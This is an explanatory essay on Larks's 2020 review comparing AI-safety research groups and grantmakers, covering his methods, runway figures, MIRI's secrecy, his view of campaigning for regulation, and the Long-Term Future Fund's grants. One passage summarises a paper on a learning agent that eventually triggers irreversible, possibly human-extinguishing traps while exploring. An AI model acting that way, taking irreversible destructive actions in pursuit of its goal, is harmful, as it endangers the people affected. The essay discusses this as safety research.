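# Larks's "2020 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison"

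## What the review was and how it compared organisations

The *2020 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* is a long survey of one year's research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), written for donors choosing which research group to fund. Its author, who uses the name Larks, published it on 21 December 2020 on two discussion sites, the EA Forum and LessWrong. The EA Forum is the main site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund ways to do the most good per dollar. LessWrong is a site about reasoning whose members took an early interest in AI.

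AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Larks wrote for readers who already thought that advanced AI might pose an existential risk, that is, a risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. He linked to a few introductions for newcomers. He did not compare AI safety with other causes, and he only briefly covered the work that some of the organisations he reviewed did on other catastrophes.

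The series began in 2016, when Larks could find assessments of single organisations but no comparison between them. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety in 2020 and since renamed Coefficient Giving, had assessed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. Larks complained that Open Philanthropy's staff had not compared MIRI with any alternative. He published his own comparison that year and repeated it every year after that. The 2018 edition won first place and $999 in the Centre for Effective Altruism's monthly prize for EA Forum posts. In its announcement, the Centre praised Larks for disclosing his connections and for hiding his conclusions so that readers could form their own first.

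The 2020 review had entries on 19 research organisations and three grantmakers that distribute other people's money, including the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes small grants. Larks kept much of the method section from 2019 with few changes. He advised against reading the review from start to finish, and tagged papers by subject, such as "Forecasting" and "ValueLearning", so that readers could search for what they wanted.

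### From papers to a verdict

Larks compared his role to that of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities and recommends a few to donors, and to that of a securities analyst, who studies companies and advises investors on which shares to buy. As he admitted in 2016, GiveWell can estimate added years of life and an analyst can look at profits, but nobody can directly measure how much a research paper lowers the chance of catastrophe. His comparison therefore weighs sums of money against his own opinion of the papers.

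Larks gathered the papers that each organisation had produced since December 2019, and listed joint work under the first author's institution. He summarised the papers that seemed relevant, usually in a paragraph that included his judgement. He asked the organisations about their past spending, planned spending and reserves, and showed draft sections to 13 of them, including funders. He then weighed each organisation's output against its resources, "subjectively" by his own account, and decided where to donate. He published the decision in rot13, a simple cipher that moves each letter 13 places in the alphabet.

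One example is his entry on Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. The paper studies agents that are certain to find the best strategy eventually. Such an agent can rule out an option only by trying it, so it must eventually try everything. If one option is a trap, meaning an action whose damage nobody can undo, the agent will set it off with probability 1 unless the traps stop working after some finite time. Larks called this "clearly kinda important", because a powerful AI could wipe out humanity while learning the best policy. He took the result to suggest that such an agent would need a mentor to keep it away from traps.

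He was less enthusiastic about *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, in which Shahar Avin and colleagues described war games they had run about AI development. Larks thought he would enjoy playing them. But conclusions such as the importance of cooperation were not new, and he suspected the designers had built them into the games.

A reader can tell which paper Larks preferred, but neither entry has a score, so the reader cannot add up one institution's entries and compare the total with another's. For several groups, Larks also quoted rankings from Riedel and Deibel, who had counted citations of safety papers from 2016 to 2020. These rankings are less helpful than they could be because Larks listed both MIRI and the AI company OpenAI as third in technical safety without explaining the tie.

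A more basic difficulty is that dividing output by budget shows what a group has achieved per dollar on average, but a donor needs to know what the next dollar would add. A small group about to hire its second researcher could have the same average as a rich group that can't find enough people to hire. Larks knew this, and in 2016 he treated the average as a starting point, to be adjusted for anything that might make extra money more or less useful. In 2020, the main figure he gave for making this adjustment was runway.

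### The runway calculation

Runway is how long an organisation can operate on the money it holds. Larks calculated it as

runway in years = (cash + pledged grants) ÷ budget for 2021.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, had about $3,892,000 and planned to spend $2,200,000 a year, enough for 1.8 years at that rate. MIRI had $13,380,000 and planned to spend $6,500,000, enough for 2.1 years. Larks published enough figures for readers to recalculate this ratio for nine organisations.

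| Organisation | Cash and pledges | 2021 budget | Recalculated (years) | As printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ought (tools for breaking up hard questions) | $3,100,000 | $1,400,000 | 2.21 | 2.2 |
| MIRI | $13,380,000 | $6,500,000 | 2.06 | 2.1 |
| CHAI | $3,892,000 | $2,200,000 | 1.77 | 1.8 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (several kinds of catastrophe) | $600,000 | $400,000 | 1.50 | 1.5 |
| Convergence (strategy research) | $37,000 | $30,000 | 1.23 | 1.2 |
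| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (support for university groups) | $2,400,000 | $2,500,000 | 0.96 | 1 |
| AI Impacts (forecasting) | $190,000 | $200,000 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| AI Safety Camp (training for new researchers) | $28,851 | $53,000 | 0.54 | 0.5 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk (long-term risks, with a focus on suffering) | $950,000 | $1,800,000 | 0.53 | 0.6 |

Only the last row doesn't match. The error is small, but correcting it makes the Center on Long-Term Risk, rather than AI Safety Camp, the group closest to running out of money.

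Larks was wary of any charity that said it needed more money because it wanted much more than about 18 months of runway. He granted that charities have reason to hold reserves, since they are costly to set up and close, and a few donors changing their minds could accidentally force one to shut down. But he objected that money held in reserve isn't being spent on research, and that next year's donors can pay for next year's work. He also worried that a charity with large reserves no longer has to convince anyone of its value. A group that enters December with a year's money and then raises more already has a buffer before its next fundraising round.

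MIRI, CHAI and Ought were comfortable on this test. Larks still planned a significant gift to CHAI, so he evidently gave the test less weight than his opinion of a group's research.

Larks called the figures "suggestive only" and said the data had many problems, but didn't list them. Some are clear from the entries. The pandemic had disrupted most spending plans. CHAI spent $1,650,000 in 2020, much less than it had planned, and at that rate its money would last almost 2.4 years instead of 1.8. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute told Larks that its core operations had closer to one year of funding than the 1.5 years he had calculated, because part of the money was for outside collaborators. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute replied that runway meant little inside a university, where it had to fund each post in full for several years. The order can also change quickly. In the 2019 review,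 CHAI had 2.2 years of runway and MIRI had 1.4.

### Why Larks relied on public work

Larks relied mainly on public information. He argued that inside information always favours the people one knows socially, whereas readers can check a judgement based on published papers. This approach meant he missed a good deal. The LessWrong writer Wei Dai had described how much of the field's discussion took place in private documents, most of which Larks could not see, and MIRI's policy was to keep most of its research private. The financial information is a partial exception, since several organisations gave Larks details directly and readers have to take those on trust.

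Larks concentrated on papers and gave little weight to outreach, because papers are easier to measure and it is hard to say who deserves credit when public interest in AI safety rises. He also believed that progress would come from persuading AI researchers through good technical work.

Larks thought many funders in the San Francisco Bay Area followed "a sort of Great Man theory of investment", in which they find a brilliant person who understands the problem and back them. He saw merit in this approach but believed in it less than they did, which he attributed to his background in institutional investment. He worried that it gives too much money to skilled talkers and to people the funder knows. Small donors also cannot easily fund individual researchers. As a concession to this approach, he had begun asking organisations who had joined or left, and found them much more willing to mention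 arrivals than departures.

In the 2016 review, Larks also argued that backing organisations keeps them accountable. He added that if talent were all that mattered, it would make little difference which organisation got the money, because much the same people would end up with jobs. Taken alone, this second point would make comparing organisations useless. Larks answered that organisations may hire different people, so a donor who cares about this still has to judge institutions. His case therefore depends on institutions differing in whom they hire and what they get out of those people, which is plausible, though he did not try to show it.

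Judging organisations by track record disadvantages new groups, whose value lies mostly in the future. Larks accepted this and thought it correct for donors without close ties to the field. He wanted charities to raise money as start-ups do, first from people who know the founders and then from the public once they have results to show. This division of labour is reasonable as long as well-connected funders find the promising new groups, because Larks's method would not identify any they missed.

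The method also worked poorly for some established groups. CHAI's academics published far more than Larks could cover, so he picked the pieces that interested him most and said that this understated their output. AI Impacts kept much of its research on web pages that it updated continuously, but Larks needed publications with dates, so he mostly discussed its blog posts. AI Impacts later pointed readers to its own summary of 2020 as more representative. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative hired engineers and assistants for university researchers and did not insist that their papers mention it, so he had very little to count.

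Larks valued technical papers much more highly than "wordy" ones, but as a non-expert he found the wordy ones much easier to understand and evaluate. He had not checked all the proofs, and he trusted researchers to report their simulations honestly. His praise for a mathematical result is therefore weaker evidence than his criticism of a prose argument, where a reader can follow the reasoning and disagree.

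### Weak research and personal ties

AI safety had become better funded and more respected, and Larks thought this had brought in a considerable amount of low-quality research, including many papers that amounted to "just use ML [machine learning] to learn ethics". He thought peer review was extremely bad at stopping it. Most people ignored such papers, which takes little effort and offends nobody.

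Larks thought that silence about weak papers was harmful. Such papers could damage the field's reputation, put off good researchers and use up scarce funding. Each reader had to work out which papers to skip, and not everyone managed it. He had met people he respected who admired work he found pointless. He had also heard, only by chance, persuasive criticism of work he himself admired.

Larks chose not to act on his own argument. He disliked acting alone and described himself as "somewhat selfishly conflict-averse", so he would continue to say nothing about most of the weak papers. Readers of the review therefore can't tell whether a paper is missing because he thought it bad, thought it irrelevant, or never read it. Yet as a reader, Larks wished that Simon Beard and colleagues at Cambridge had "named and shamed" when they mentioned that people studying existential risk sometimes used discredited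 forecasting methods.

He was more forthcoming about himself. He had been a summer fellow at MIRI when it was still called the Singularity Institute, and had volunteered briefly at Giving What We Can, a part of CEA. His wife had done contract work for Open Philanthropy. He said that he had no other financial ties to the organisations apart from his donations. In 2016 he had also mentioned that he had applied, perhaps unsuccessfully, for a job at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and that he had personal friends at many of the groups. These are real connections to organisations he was judging, but using public papers limits the harm, since a reader who suspects favouritism can read the same work.

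### First readers

The review was popular on both the EA Forum and LessWrong. The EA Forum (2020) listing shows it with 16 comments and 155 points, the site's measure of readers' votes. Four other posts from the same day have between 36 and 79 points. On LessWrong the review had 142 points, according to the links stored beneath a question thread that the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) held earlier that month.

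Rohin Shah, who ran the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of new research, wrote that anyone who wanted to donate to an organisation working on AI alignment or existential risk should read the review. "I look forward to this post every year," he added, calling it a stark demonstration of how much his own newsletter left out. Larks had praised the newsletter lavishly in the review. Alex Flint, another writer on alignment, opened his *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review* by saying that drawing conclusions for donors from so many papers was much harder than summarising them.

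In early 2022, in a discussion of LessWrong's *Voting Results for the 2020 Review*, one of the site's organisers cited Larks's annual surveys as an example of posts the team had left out of its books because they were extremely long and of little relevance three years later.

Larks wrote the review for donors deciding where to give that winter, and some of them used it. One commenter said it made them more inclined to give to the LTFF. Another used it when a donation-matching scheme opened and they needed to assess more organisations quickly. A third went through the entries and chose the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative as the best opportunity. None of them said how much they gave.

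## How it treated secret research and political work

Donors who used the review could choose only among groups whose work Larks had been able to assess. He could not see most of MIRI's work, though he accepted that some secrecy in the field was right. Political work was easier to examine, but he thought campaigning for AI regulation could do harm.

### Which research should be open

Larks thought there was "a strong case" against openness in capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. He gave no credit to projects that aimed to "democratize AI". He thought openness was clearly best for most safety research. But some safety research is an infohazard, meaning true information that could cause harm if it spread, and he thought researchers should not publish it.

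Larks didn't set out the case against openness about capabilities. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had modelled teams racing to build AI and concluded that openness could make the race more dangerous. In 2018 rk and Sempere argued that this conclusion depended on a sudden jump in the model's probability of success. Larks agreed and wrote that he was now less confident that openness was bad, but he kept the sentence about "a strong case" in that year's review and the next three.

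In 2020 he found some support for secrecy in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe. People who find flaws in software normally publish them after a delay. Critics of OpenAI had cited this custom when it at first withheld its language model GPT-2. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that the custom may not suit AI, and Larks thought the critics needed an answer.

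Larks disliked it when ordinary safety research was behind paywalls or in expensive books, and he found it "a constant shock" how many organisations did useful research and then failed to put it on their own websites.

Outsiders can't easily tell which of a group's safety results are dangerous. A method for controlling an AI system may also help someone build a stronger one, and only someone who has read the result can judge how much. Donors therefore have to take the researchers' word that secrecy is necessary.

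### Paying for research that donors cannot read

Larks saw risks both in funding secret research and in refusing to fund it. If donors pay people who say their work is important and must be secret, charlatans can exploit donors and researchers can slack off unnoticed. But if donors refuse, researchers have a financial incentive to reveal dangerous ideas. He even wondered whether it was wise to publicise that someone else was doing secret research.

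Waiting doesn't help a donor judge secret research much, because a group that made dangerous discoveries and one that made none would both publish nothing. The donor can judge only by the staff's reputation and earlier work, which become less informative as the years pass.

In 2018 Larks considered several ways donors might come to trust secret research. Major donors could read the work and vouch for it to smaller ones, though he was not aware of MIRI doing this. Employees might expose wrongdoing without leaking dangerous ideas. Donors could also fund people whose strict moral code they understood and trusted, but he did not think the staff of MIRI, or of many other organisations, met that standard. Asking major donors to vouch for the work seems the most practical of these ideas, but it would make small donors rely on insiders, which Larks had tried to avoid by using public papers.

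He later became such an insider himself. In 2020 he worried that an anonymous grant by the LTFF weakened donors' oversight. In his 2021 review he called the fund's public reporting weak but was satisfied with what it had told him privately. He also told readers that he had many conflicts of interest and could not disclose them all, so they too had to take more on trust.

### MIRI's undisclosed research

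MIRI was the hardest case. Its *2018 Update* (2018) described research directions begun the year before and explained its decision to share less of its work. Under this policy of nondisclosure by default, results stayed inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Larks had expected secret projects alongside the public ones, but nearly everything became private, and by his account MIRI published "essentially nothing" in 2018.

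Larks had given to MIRI for many years because he thought its work was groundbreaking and hard to replace. In 2018 he wrote that he could not "in good faith" donate again without more disclosure. He conceded that MIRI was in just the sort of position that might call for extreme secrecy, and that without secrecy careful researchers might avoid risky topics altogether. But he thought the lack of publications could also mean that MIRI had produced nothing worth publishing, or that its staff enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets. In 2019 he added that talented, reclusive teams have often spent years on pointless work.

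Larks thought secrecy could also hurt the research itself. In 2019 he read two philosophers' analyses of functional decision theory, MIRI's account of rational choice. He thought their criticisms were mostly mistaken, but the analyses convinced him that MIRI's researchers had misunderstood the academic work they were criticising. He suspected that secrecy had worsened MIRI's isolation from academia.

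MIRI spent $7.5 million in 2020, and Larks had three forum posts by its staff to review, all of which he admired. In one, Evan Hubinger compared eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI by how well each might solve the alignment problem and whether its users could keep up with less careful rivals. In his coded conclusion, Larks wrote that MIRI seemed to have "good people and a good track record", but he would not support funding "a large organisation without tangible evidence for many years".

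On 21 December 2020, the day Larks published his review, MIRI announced a change of plan. According to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), senior staff had become more pessimistic about the research directions begun in 2017, which included a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization". Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, said these directions had "at this point, largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in them to keep them as the main effort. MIRI told supporters in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) that it would scale the work back and look for new approaches.

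Larks added a note to his review on 25 December, saying that he had not had time to absorb the news. He described the disappointing work as research on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what agents are and how they decide. This was not quite right, because MIRI was still working on agent foundations, and one of the posts Larks had just praised, Scott Garrabrant's *Cartesian Frames*, belonged to that field.

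Donors who trusted MIRI enough to fund its 2017 research directions supported work that MIRI's leaders later considered mostly a failure, so Larks's caution looks sound. But MIRI disclosed this voluntarily, which a charlatan would be unlikely to do. Open research often fails too, so secrecy may not have been the cause.

Larks had not foreseen the failure either, although MIRI had reported in December 2019 that it was disappointed with its concrete results. In his 2019 review, he gave this admission little weight because he thought such self-assessments mostly reflected how optimistic or "salesy" an organisation was.

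Larks's refusal to donate probably put little pressure on MIRI to reveal dangerous ideas, because MIRI described its funding as good and ran no fundraiser that winter. The risk he worried about is greater for a small group that cannot pay its staff without new donors.

In 2021, after most of MIRI's engineers had left, Larks wrote that the failure of its secret programme had not changed his opinion much, because he had never given the programme much credit. MIRI kept its nondisclosure policy. Without naming MIRI, he wrote in that year's conclusion that some of the groups he thought did the best research disclosed too little for him to evaluate them.

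### The argument against campaigning for regulation

Larks put his hopes in persuading AI researchers, and in 2020 he agreed with Haydn Belfield of Cambridge that researchers had real power to change things through activism. In 2021 he explained more fully that as more researchers came to care about safety, workers, managers and specialist investors would voluntarily choose safer methods, without politicians or voters having to act. He admitted the plan had weak spots, such as China.

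Larks objected to campaigning for regulation before leading experts agree on it, because he thought this makes their agreement less likely. On technical subjects, he argued, officials make policy in consultation with outside experts and interest groups, and no useful policy will pass until the leading experts agree. Researchers may mistake the campaigning for ignorant fear of technology, like opposition to genetically modified food, and come to see safety advocates as opponents. People who see safety law as a burden to evade will be harder to persuade to take extra precautions, and the law may not even work. He concluded that policy outreach to the general public was "probably negative in expectation", meaning he expected it to do more harm than good on average.

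The account of how officials make policy is reasonable for routine rules, but Larks applied it especially to subjects "that are more technical than emotional". A risk of human extinction could easily become an emotional subject, and politicians would then listen to voters as well as experts. Larks had just seen this happen with the pandemic, when by his count partisan positions in the United States flipped three times without producing an effective response. That is a good reason to fear public controversy, but it also suggests that experts might lose control of AI policy whatever safety advocates did.

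The claim that no useful policy passes without expert agreement is hard to test because it depends on what counts as useful. Larks's own example of climate change suggests that agreement is not enough. Climate scientists broadly agreed on the cause of global warming for decades while governments did much less than those scientists advised. Scientists and campaigners are also usually on the same side in climate politics. AI is different because many of its leading researchers work for the companies that regulation would restrict. This makes Larks's fear of hostility more plausible, although some of those researchers would resist regulation however tactfully it was proposed.

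Nuclear power was the only case Larks could think of in which scientists were relatively happy with strict safety rules, and many of the people who first raised concerns about it were scientists. (In 2018 he had also used it as an example of a technology that attracts ignorant opposition, but he dropped that example the next year.) The case supports his view that warnings carry more weight when they come from within a field. But by 2020 people within AI had also raised concerns, including Stuart Russell, who founded CHAI and co-wrote a leading AI textbook.

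In the 2020 review Larks added that regulation had basically ended progress in nuclear power, which greatly harmed the climate. This goes too far, since China has kept building reactors. The lesson for AI is also less clear than he made it sound, because slower progress in clean energy is a loss, but people who think advanced AI could kill everyone may want its development to slow down.

Larks's argument also has a gap, because his reasons concern attempts to make governments regulate research, while his conclusion is about talking to the general public. The conclusion follows only if public outreach leads to demands for regulation or offends researchers in the same way, and he gave no evidence for either. The public may even have been more receptive than researchers. In 2021 Larks reviewed a survey of machine learning researchers by Zhang and colleagues, and was disappointed that the researchers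 seemed less concerned about aligning AI with human values than the public was.

### Near-term issues and the Windfall Clause

Larks was sceptical of the connection many people wanted to make between existential risk and problems that AI was already causing or soon would. He thought manufacturers had good reasons to prevent self-driving car accidents, and that any accidents would be local tragedies unless hackers crashed all the cars at once. He expected new jobs to replace lost ones, at least until AI could do everything that people can, and by then there would be bigger worries. He considered algorithmic bias an essentially political issue, though he saw some connection to the problem of teaching AI human values.

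Larks found it somewhat disingenuous to use near-term problems to introduce people to larger risks, and thought that weak arguments could discredit strong ones. One paper, for example, had rejected a precautionary approach to AI on the basis of rejecting bad arguments about unemployment. He also blamed worries about near-term problems for laws he considered harmful, such as the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) and similar privacy rules, which he said had made it harder to track the pandemic. He was intrigued by the idea that talk of near-term problems might protect AI developers from criticism, since they could answer a question about extinction by pointing to their work on privacy.

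The opposing view is that modest laws prepare governments for more important ones. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, argued that banning such weapons would be practice for regulating AI. Larks summarised this argument without giving an opinion. In 2021 he accepted that near-term work might create institutions that became useful later, but he doubted that the EU's proposed AI law would do this, because the EU often fails to amend regulations with clear flaws.

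*The Windfall Clause*, by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies promise to donate a share of any profits above a high threshold. The proposal does not depend on new laws. The promise costs almost nothing now, because such profits are a remote prospect, but it would be very valuable if one company gained a decisive lead. Larks was "not very enthusiastic", mainly because he thought the clause would do little to reduce existential risk. This is a fair objection, since the clause is mostly about sharing the benefits of AI that has already turned out well.

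He preferred ideas such as encouraging AI companies to consolidate, presumably so that fewer would be racing. But competition authorities can block mergers, so this would also need political work. In 2021, when discussing whether EU competition law would let AI companies cooperate on safety, Larks suggested campaigning to weaken such laws.

### Replies from Alex Flint and the Future of Life Institute

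In *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*, Alex Flint said that he basically agreed with Larks about policy. He summarised their shared view as that direct engagement with policymakers is helpful but broad outreach is probably harmful. Larks's argument doesn't include the claim that direct engagement is helpful, and in it Larks called direct attempts to get governments to regulate AI research "very adversarial". Larks came closest to that claim elsewhere in the review, calling it worthwhile, if a big ask, to urge Britain's planned research funding agency to focus on existential risks, but this concerned research funding rather than regulation.

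Flint also saw few compelling reasons to publish policy research, because its main use would be broad outreach. Flint overlooked officials and their advisers, who can use published research without a public campaign.

A commenter from FLI made the case for such research. Congress had just told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, to develop a framework for assessing AI risks, and the commenter thought getting this right would be extremely important. FLI planned to connect technical researchers with the agency but, according to the commenter, was very short of resources for the job. Larks's argument hardly applies to this kind of work, in which experts advise officials on a technical document, and which is close to his own description of how governments make good policy.

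### What happened later

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary for companies, so it gave researchers little reason to feel that the government was punishing them.

MIRI's next change of course challenged Larks's position more directly. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* turned the institute towards policy and public outreach. One reader who welcomed the change agreed that technical research was very unlikely to solve alignment in time and concluded that AI development had to slow down, but wondered whether staff hired for their technical knowledge could do such different work. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the public that called for an international halt. Larks had valued MIRI for technical research that others would not do, but it was now focusing on the kind of outreach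 he thought was probably harmful. MIRI no longer shared his assumption that there was enough time to win over researchers with good technical papers.

California provides the best test of what Larks said about experts. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Leading researchers were divided, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supporting the bill and Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li opposing it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then asked a group of experts co-led by Li to advise on regulation. Their report helped shape a milder law, SB 53, which he signed in September 2025. Both outcomes are much as Larks would have expected, since experts disagreed about the first bill and their advice informed the second.

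SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. Legislators passed these laws while researchers still disagreed about how dangerous AI was, so passing them evidently didn't require full agreement. Larks could reply that the laws are not useful enough to count, and it is too early to tell whether they make AI safer.

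The split over SB 1047 is weak evidence on whether campaigning turns researchers against safety. Hinton and Bengio took the campaigners' side, and a researcher can care deeply about safety and still object to a bill's terms. Surveying the same researchers before and after a public campaign would be a better test.

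## The Long-Term Future Fund as a way to reach small projects

Larks's method suited organisations that published papers and asked the public for money, but it was little help in finding individuals such as a student who couldn't afford a laptop or a mathematician working alone. Small donors rarely hear of such people and usually can't claim a tax deduction for giving to them. The LTFF could find them and pay them through a charity, so Larks reviewed it alongside the research groups.

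### How the fund worked in 2020

CEA set up the LTFF in 2017 as one of four funds whose managers choose grants on donors' behalf. Five unpaid managers ran it in 2020. Matt Wage (the chair), Helen Toner and Oliver Habryka (who worked on LessWrong) had served before. Adam Gleave, a PhD student at CHAI, and Asya Bergal, a researcher at AI Impacts, joined that year.

The fund took applications in rounds, three of them in 2020, and made a few grants in between. Gleave explained on the EA Forum that managers scored each application from −5 to +5, with 0 meaning no impact, and that the threshold for funding was 2.5. Because the fund averaged the scores, one enthusiastic manager could get a proposal funded even if the others thought it slightly too weak. For example, scores of 5, 2, 2, 2 and 2 average 2.6, which is above the threshold.

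Formally, the managers recommended grants and CEA checked each recommendation before paying, as the Long-Term Future Fund had told readers in 2019. To Larks's knowledge, CEA approved every recommendation in 2020. The managers then published a report on each round that named the recipients and amounts and usually gave their reasons.

### What Larks thought of the grants

Larks put the year's grants at about $1.5 million. The printed totals for the three rounds were $488,350 in April, $394,200 in September and $505,000 in November, or $1,387,550 in all. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) later gave the fund's 2020 spending as $1.4 million. Most of the difference between Larks's figure and the printed totals comes from April, when the individual grants listed in EA Funds' *April 2020* (2020) add up to $552,900, about $65,000 more than the total printed above them. Correcting for this brings the year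 to about $1.45 million, so Larks's figure was fair.

Larks estimates that about two thirds of the money went to AI. The largest grant, up to $150,000, paid for Richard Ngo to do a PhD on the analogy between human intelligence and advanced AI. Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher, received $100,000 to work on a mathematical theory of alignment. The smallest grant, $3,579, funded a study of how long universities, foundations and Catholic orders last, which bears on whether a charity could save money for centuries.

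Larks thought most of the grants were at least plausible and many were "quite good indeed", and he considered none from 2020 egregious. The only non-AI grant he questioned, from the November 2019 round, subsidized a therapist's move to the Bay Area. He thought it belonged in a different fund.

Larks was most enthusiastic about individual research, events and online platforms. He was "somewhat sceptical" of paying people to "level up" by studying on their own until they were ready for research, but he didn't explain why. Bergal later defended such grants in a follow-up to the fund managers' question session on the EA Forum, which ran from 4 to 7 December. She argued that if a smart person tries AI safety and turns out to be good at it, a small grant has in a sense bought a lifetime of research. Her argument works only if enough of these people succeed and few of them would have entered the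 field anyway. The fund had no systematic evidence on either point, because it looked closely at past grants only when someone applied for a renewal.

### The "tax" on donors

Larks's main criticism was that over a third of the money had gone to major organisations. He argued that many donors can judge for themselves whether to support a large organisation that publicly asks for donations. They give to the LTFF to reach small projects they would otherwise never hear of, so they will see its grants to large organisations as a mild "tax".

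The donor loses from the tax only if the managers choose a worse large organisation than the donor would have. As an invented example, suppose a donor gives the fund $1,000, and the managers spend $650 on small projects and $350 on large organisations. The donor could not have found the small projects alone, but could have given the $350 directly to a large organisation, and would have chosen CHAI. If the managers also choose CHAI, the donor loses nothing. If they choose a group that does 80% as much good per dollar, their $350 does as much good as $280 given to CHAI, so the tax is $70. If they know more than the donor and choose a better group than CHAI, the $350 does more good than it would have if the donor had given it directly.

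Larks himself probably paid some of this tax. He refused to fund MIRI because he could not see most of its research, but the LTFF gave MIRI $100,000, or about $69 of every $1,000 it granted that year. Toner, who wrote up the grant, agreed that MIRI was hard to evaluate. She relied on the team's track record, some good recent hires and the fact that a leading philosophy journal had accepted one of its decision theory papers. The fund's $75,000 grant to CHAI cost Larks nothing, because he was planning to give to CHAI anyway.

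Larks did not list the organisations he counted as major. Judging from the published grants, there seem to be six candidates, and all of them could raise money in their own names.

| Round in 2020 | All listed grants | To established organisations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | $552,900 | $268,200 (80,000 Hours, MIRI, Rethink Priorities) | 49% |
| September | $394,200 | $200,000 (CHAI, AI Impacts, Center for Election Science) | 51% |
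| November | $505,497 | $0 | 0% |
| Whole year | $1,452,597 | $468,200 | 32% |

80,000 Hours gives career advice, Rethink Priorities does research for the EA movement, and the Center for Election Science promotes a voting method that lets people approve several candidates. Adding $65,000 for the forecasting site Metaculus brings the share to 37%, so "over a third" is about right. Larks admitted that some of the organisations were small.

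The yearly figure doesn't show how sharply the grants to organisations changed between rounds. In their September report, the managers said they would continue to focus on individuals and small projects, since large funders were less active there and ordinary donors could not easily make such grants. Larks quoted this and was disappointed that grants to large organisations had grown since 2019. About half the money in the September report had gone to established organisations. In the next round, the only organisation to receive anything was a summer programme for Cambridge students, which got $32,660. This fits what the managers had said they would do, but one round is too little to prove a new policy.

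Larks was also guessing at what donors wanted, and some would have welcomed the grants that Larks called a tax. In a survey EA Funds ran earlier in 2020, these donors asked for more grants to established, reputable institutions because they found such grants easier to understand.

### What the managers said about large organisations

The managers had discussed most of this before Larks published. In the Long-Term Future Fund's question session, someone asked why all but one of the November grants had gone to individuals. Habryka replied that without the LTFF there would be a big gap in funding for people trying out new projects. Open Philanthropy very rarely made grants below about $300,000, and many donors avoided individuals and young groups without charitable status. The managers had wide networks and could quickly get references for someone with no track record. Habryka thought much more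 of the LTFF's money would go to established organisations if Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker, did not exist.

Habryka also doubted that the managers could supervise large organisations. If a new group's budget grew to $1 million a year, he thought they could not check its work well enough to justify giving it even $500,000. Three grants of that size would also use up nearly all of the fund's budget. He was comfortable funding established organisations that other evaluators had already examined, if the managers could talk to those evaluators. This supports Larks, because a donor is more likely to be able to judge an organisation alone if others have already examined it.

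Gleave agreed that the process was too light for large grants, but he was more hopeful that the fund could learn to make them, perhaps with a separate team. For now he was "not excited about funding more large organisations", because he thought extra money did less good there.

The large grants are best defended case by case. When Wage recommended $100,000 for 80,000 Hours in April, the organisation had missed its fundraising target and seemed to be running out of likely funders. A fund that watches the whole field can fill such a gap faster than scattered donors. The September grants are harder to defend in this way. The largest, $75,000 each, went to CHAI, where Gleave worked, and AI Impacts, where Bergal worked. Each manager stayed out of the decision on their own group, but the grants still fit Larks's worry that funders favour people they know.

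A commenter on the review thought Larks's point was reasonable but said they would not feel taxed if the managers decided that an established organisation could make the best use of their money, as long as a meaningful fraction still went to projects they would not have heard of. The fund met that condition in 2020, since about two thirds of its money did not go to established organisations.

### The anonymous grant

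The November round included the fund's first anonymous grant, of up to $40,000, to a PhD student working on technical AI safety. Gleave explained in EA Funds' *November 2020* (2020) that the student's low university pay was interfering with their research. They could not afford a new laptop, for example, and money worries made burnout more likely. They were applying for other funding and would return part of the grant if they got it.

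The student strongly preferred not to have a public report about them. The managers could have passed the application to a private donor who publishes nothing, but they funded it themselves and described it without naming the student, partly to show other applicants that this was possible. They had heard that the public reports might be discouraging people from applying.

Gleave acknowledged that anonymity made the fund less accountable to its donors and described several safeguards. All five managers supported the grant, and none had a conflict of interest. They also asked Rohin Shah, who had no role at the fund, to review it. Shah thought it was clearly good enough to fund. His main concern, which he considered minor, was that the student might leave safety research after graduating. Gleave asked readers whether the fund should make such grants again and what other safeguards it should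 use.

Shah was a sensible choice because he knew the research well. But he had recently finished his PhD at CHAI, where Gleave was still a student, so he was not a complete outsider. In such a small field, most people able to judge a student's work probably know the managers.

Larks was fairly confident that the grant was good, and he sympathised with anyone who wanted privacy when "begging for money from weird people for a weird purpose". He said it would not be a severe mistake to fund anyone he knew of with a strong track record in technical AI safety. Here he slightly misremembered the report. Gleave had credited the student with a strong record in technical AI research and a clear interest in safety, which is a weaker claim, and Shah worried that this interest might not last.

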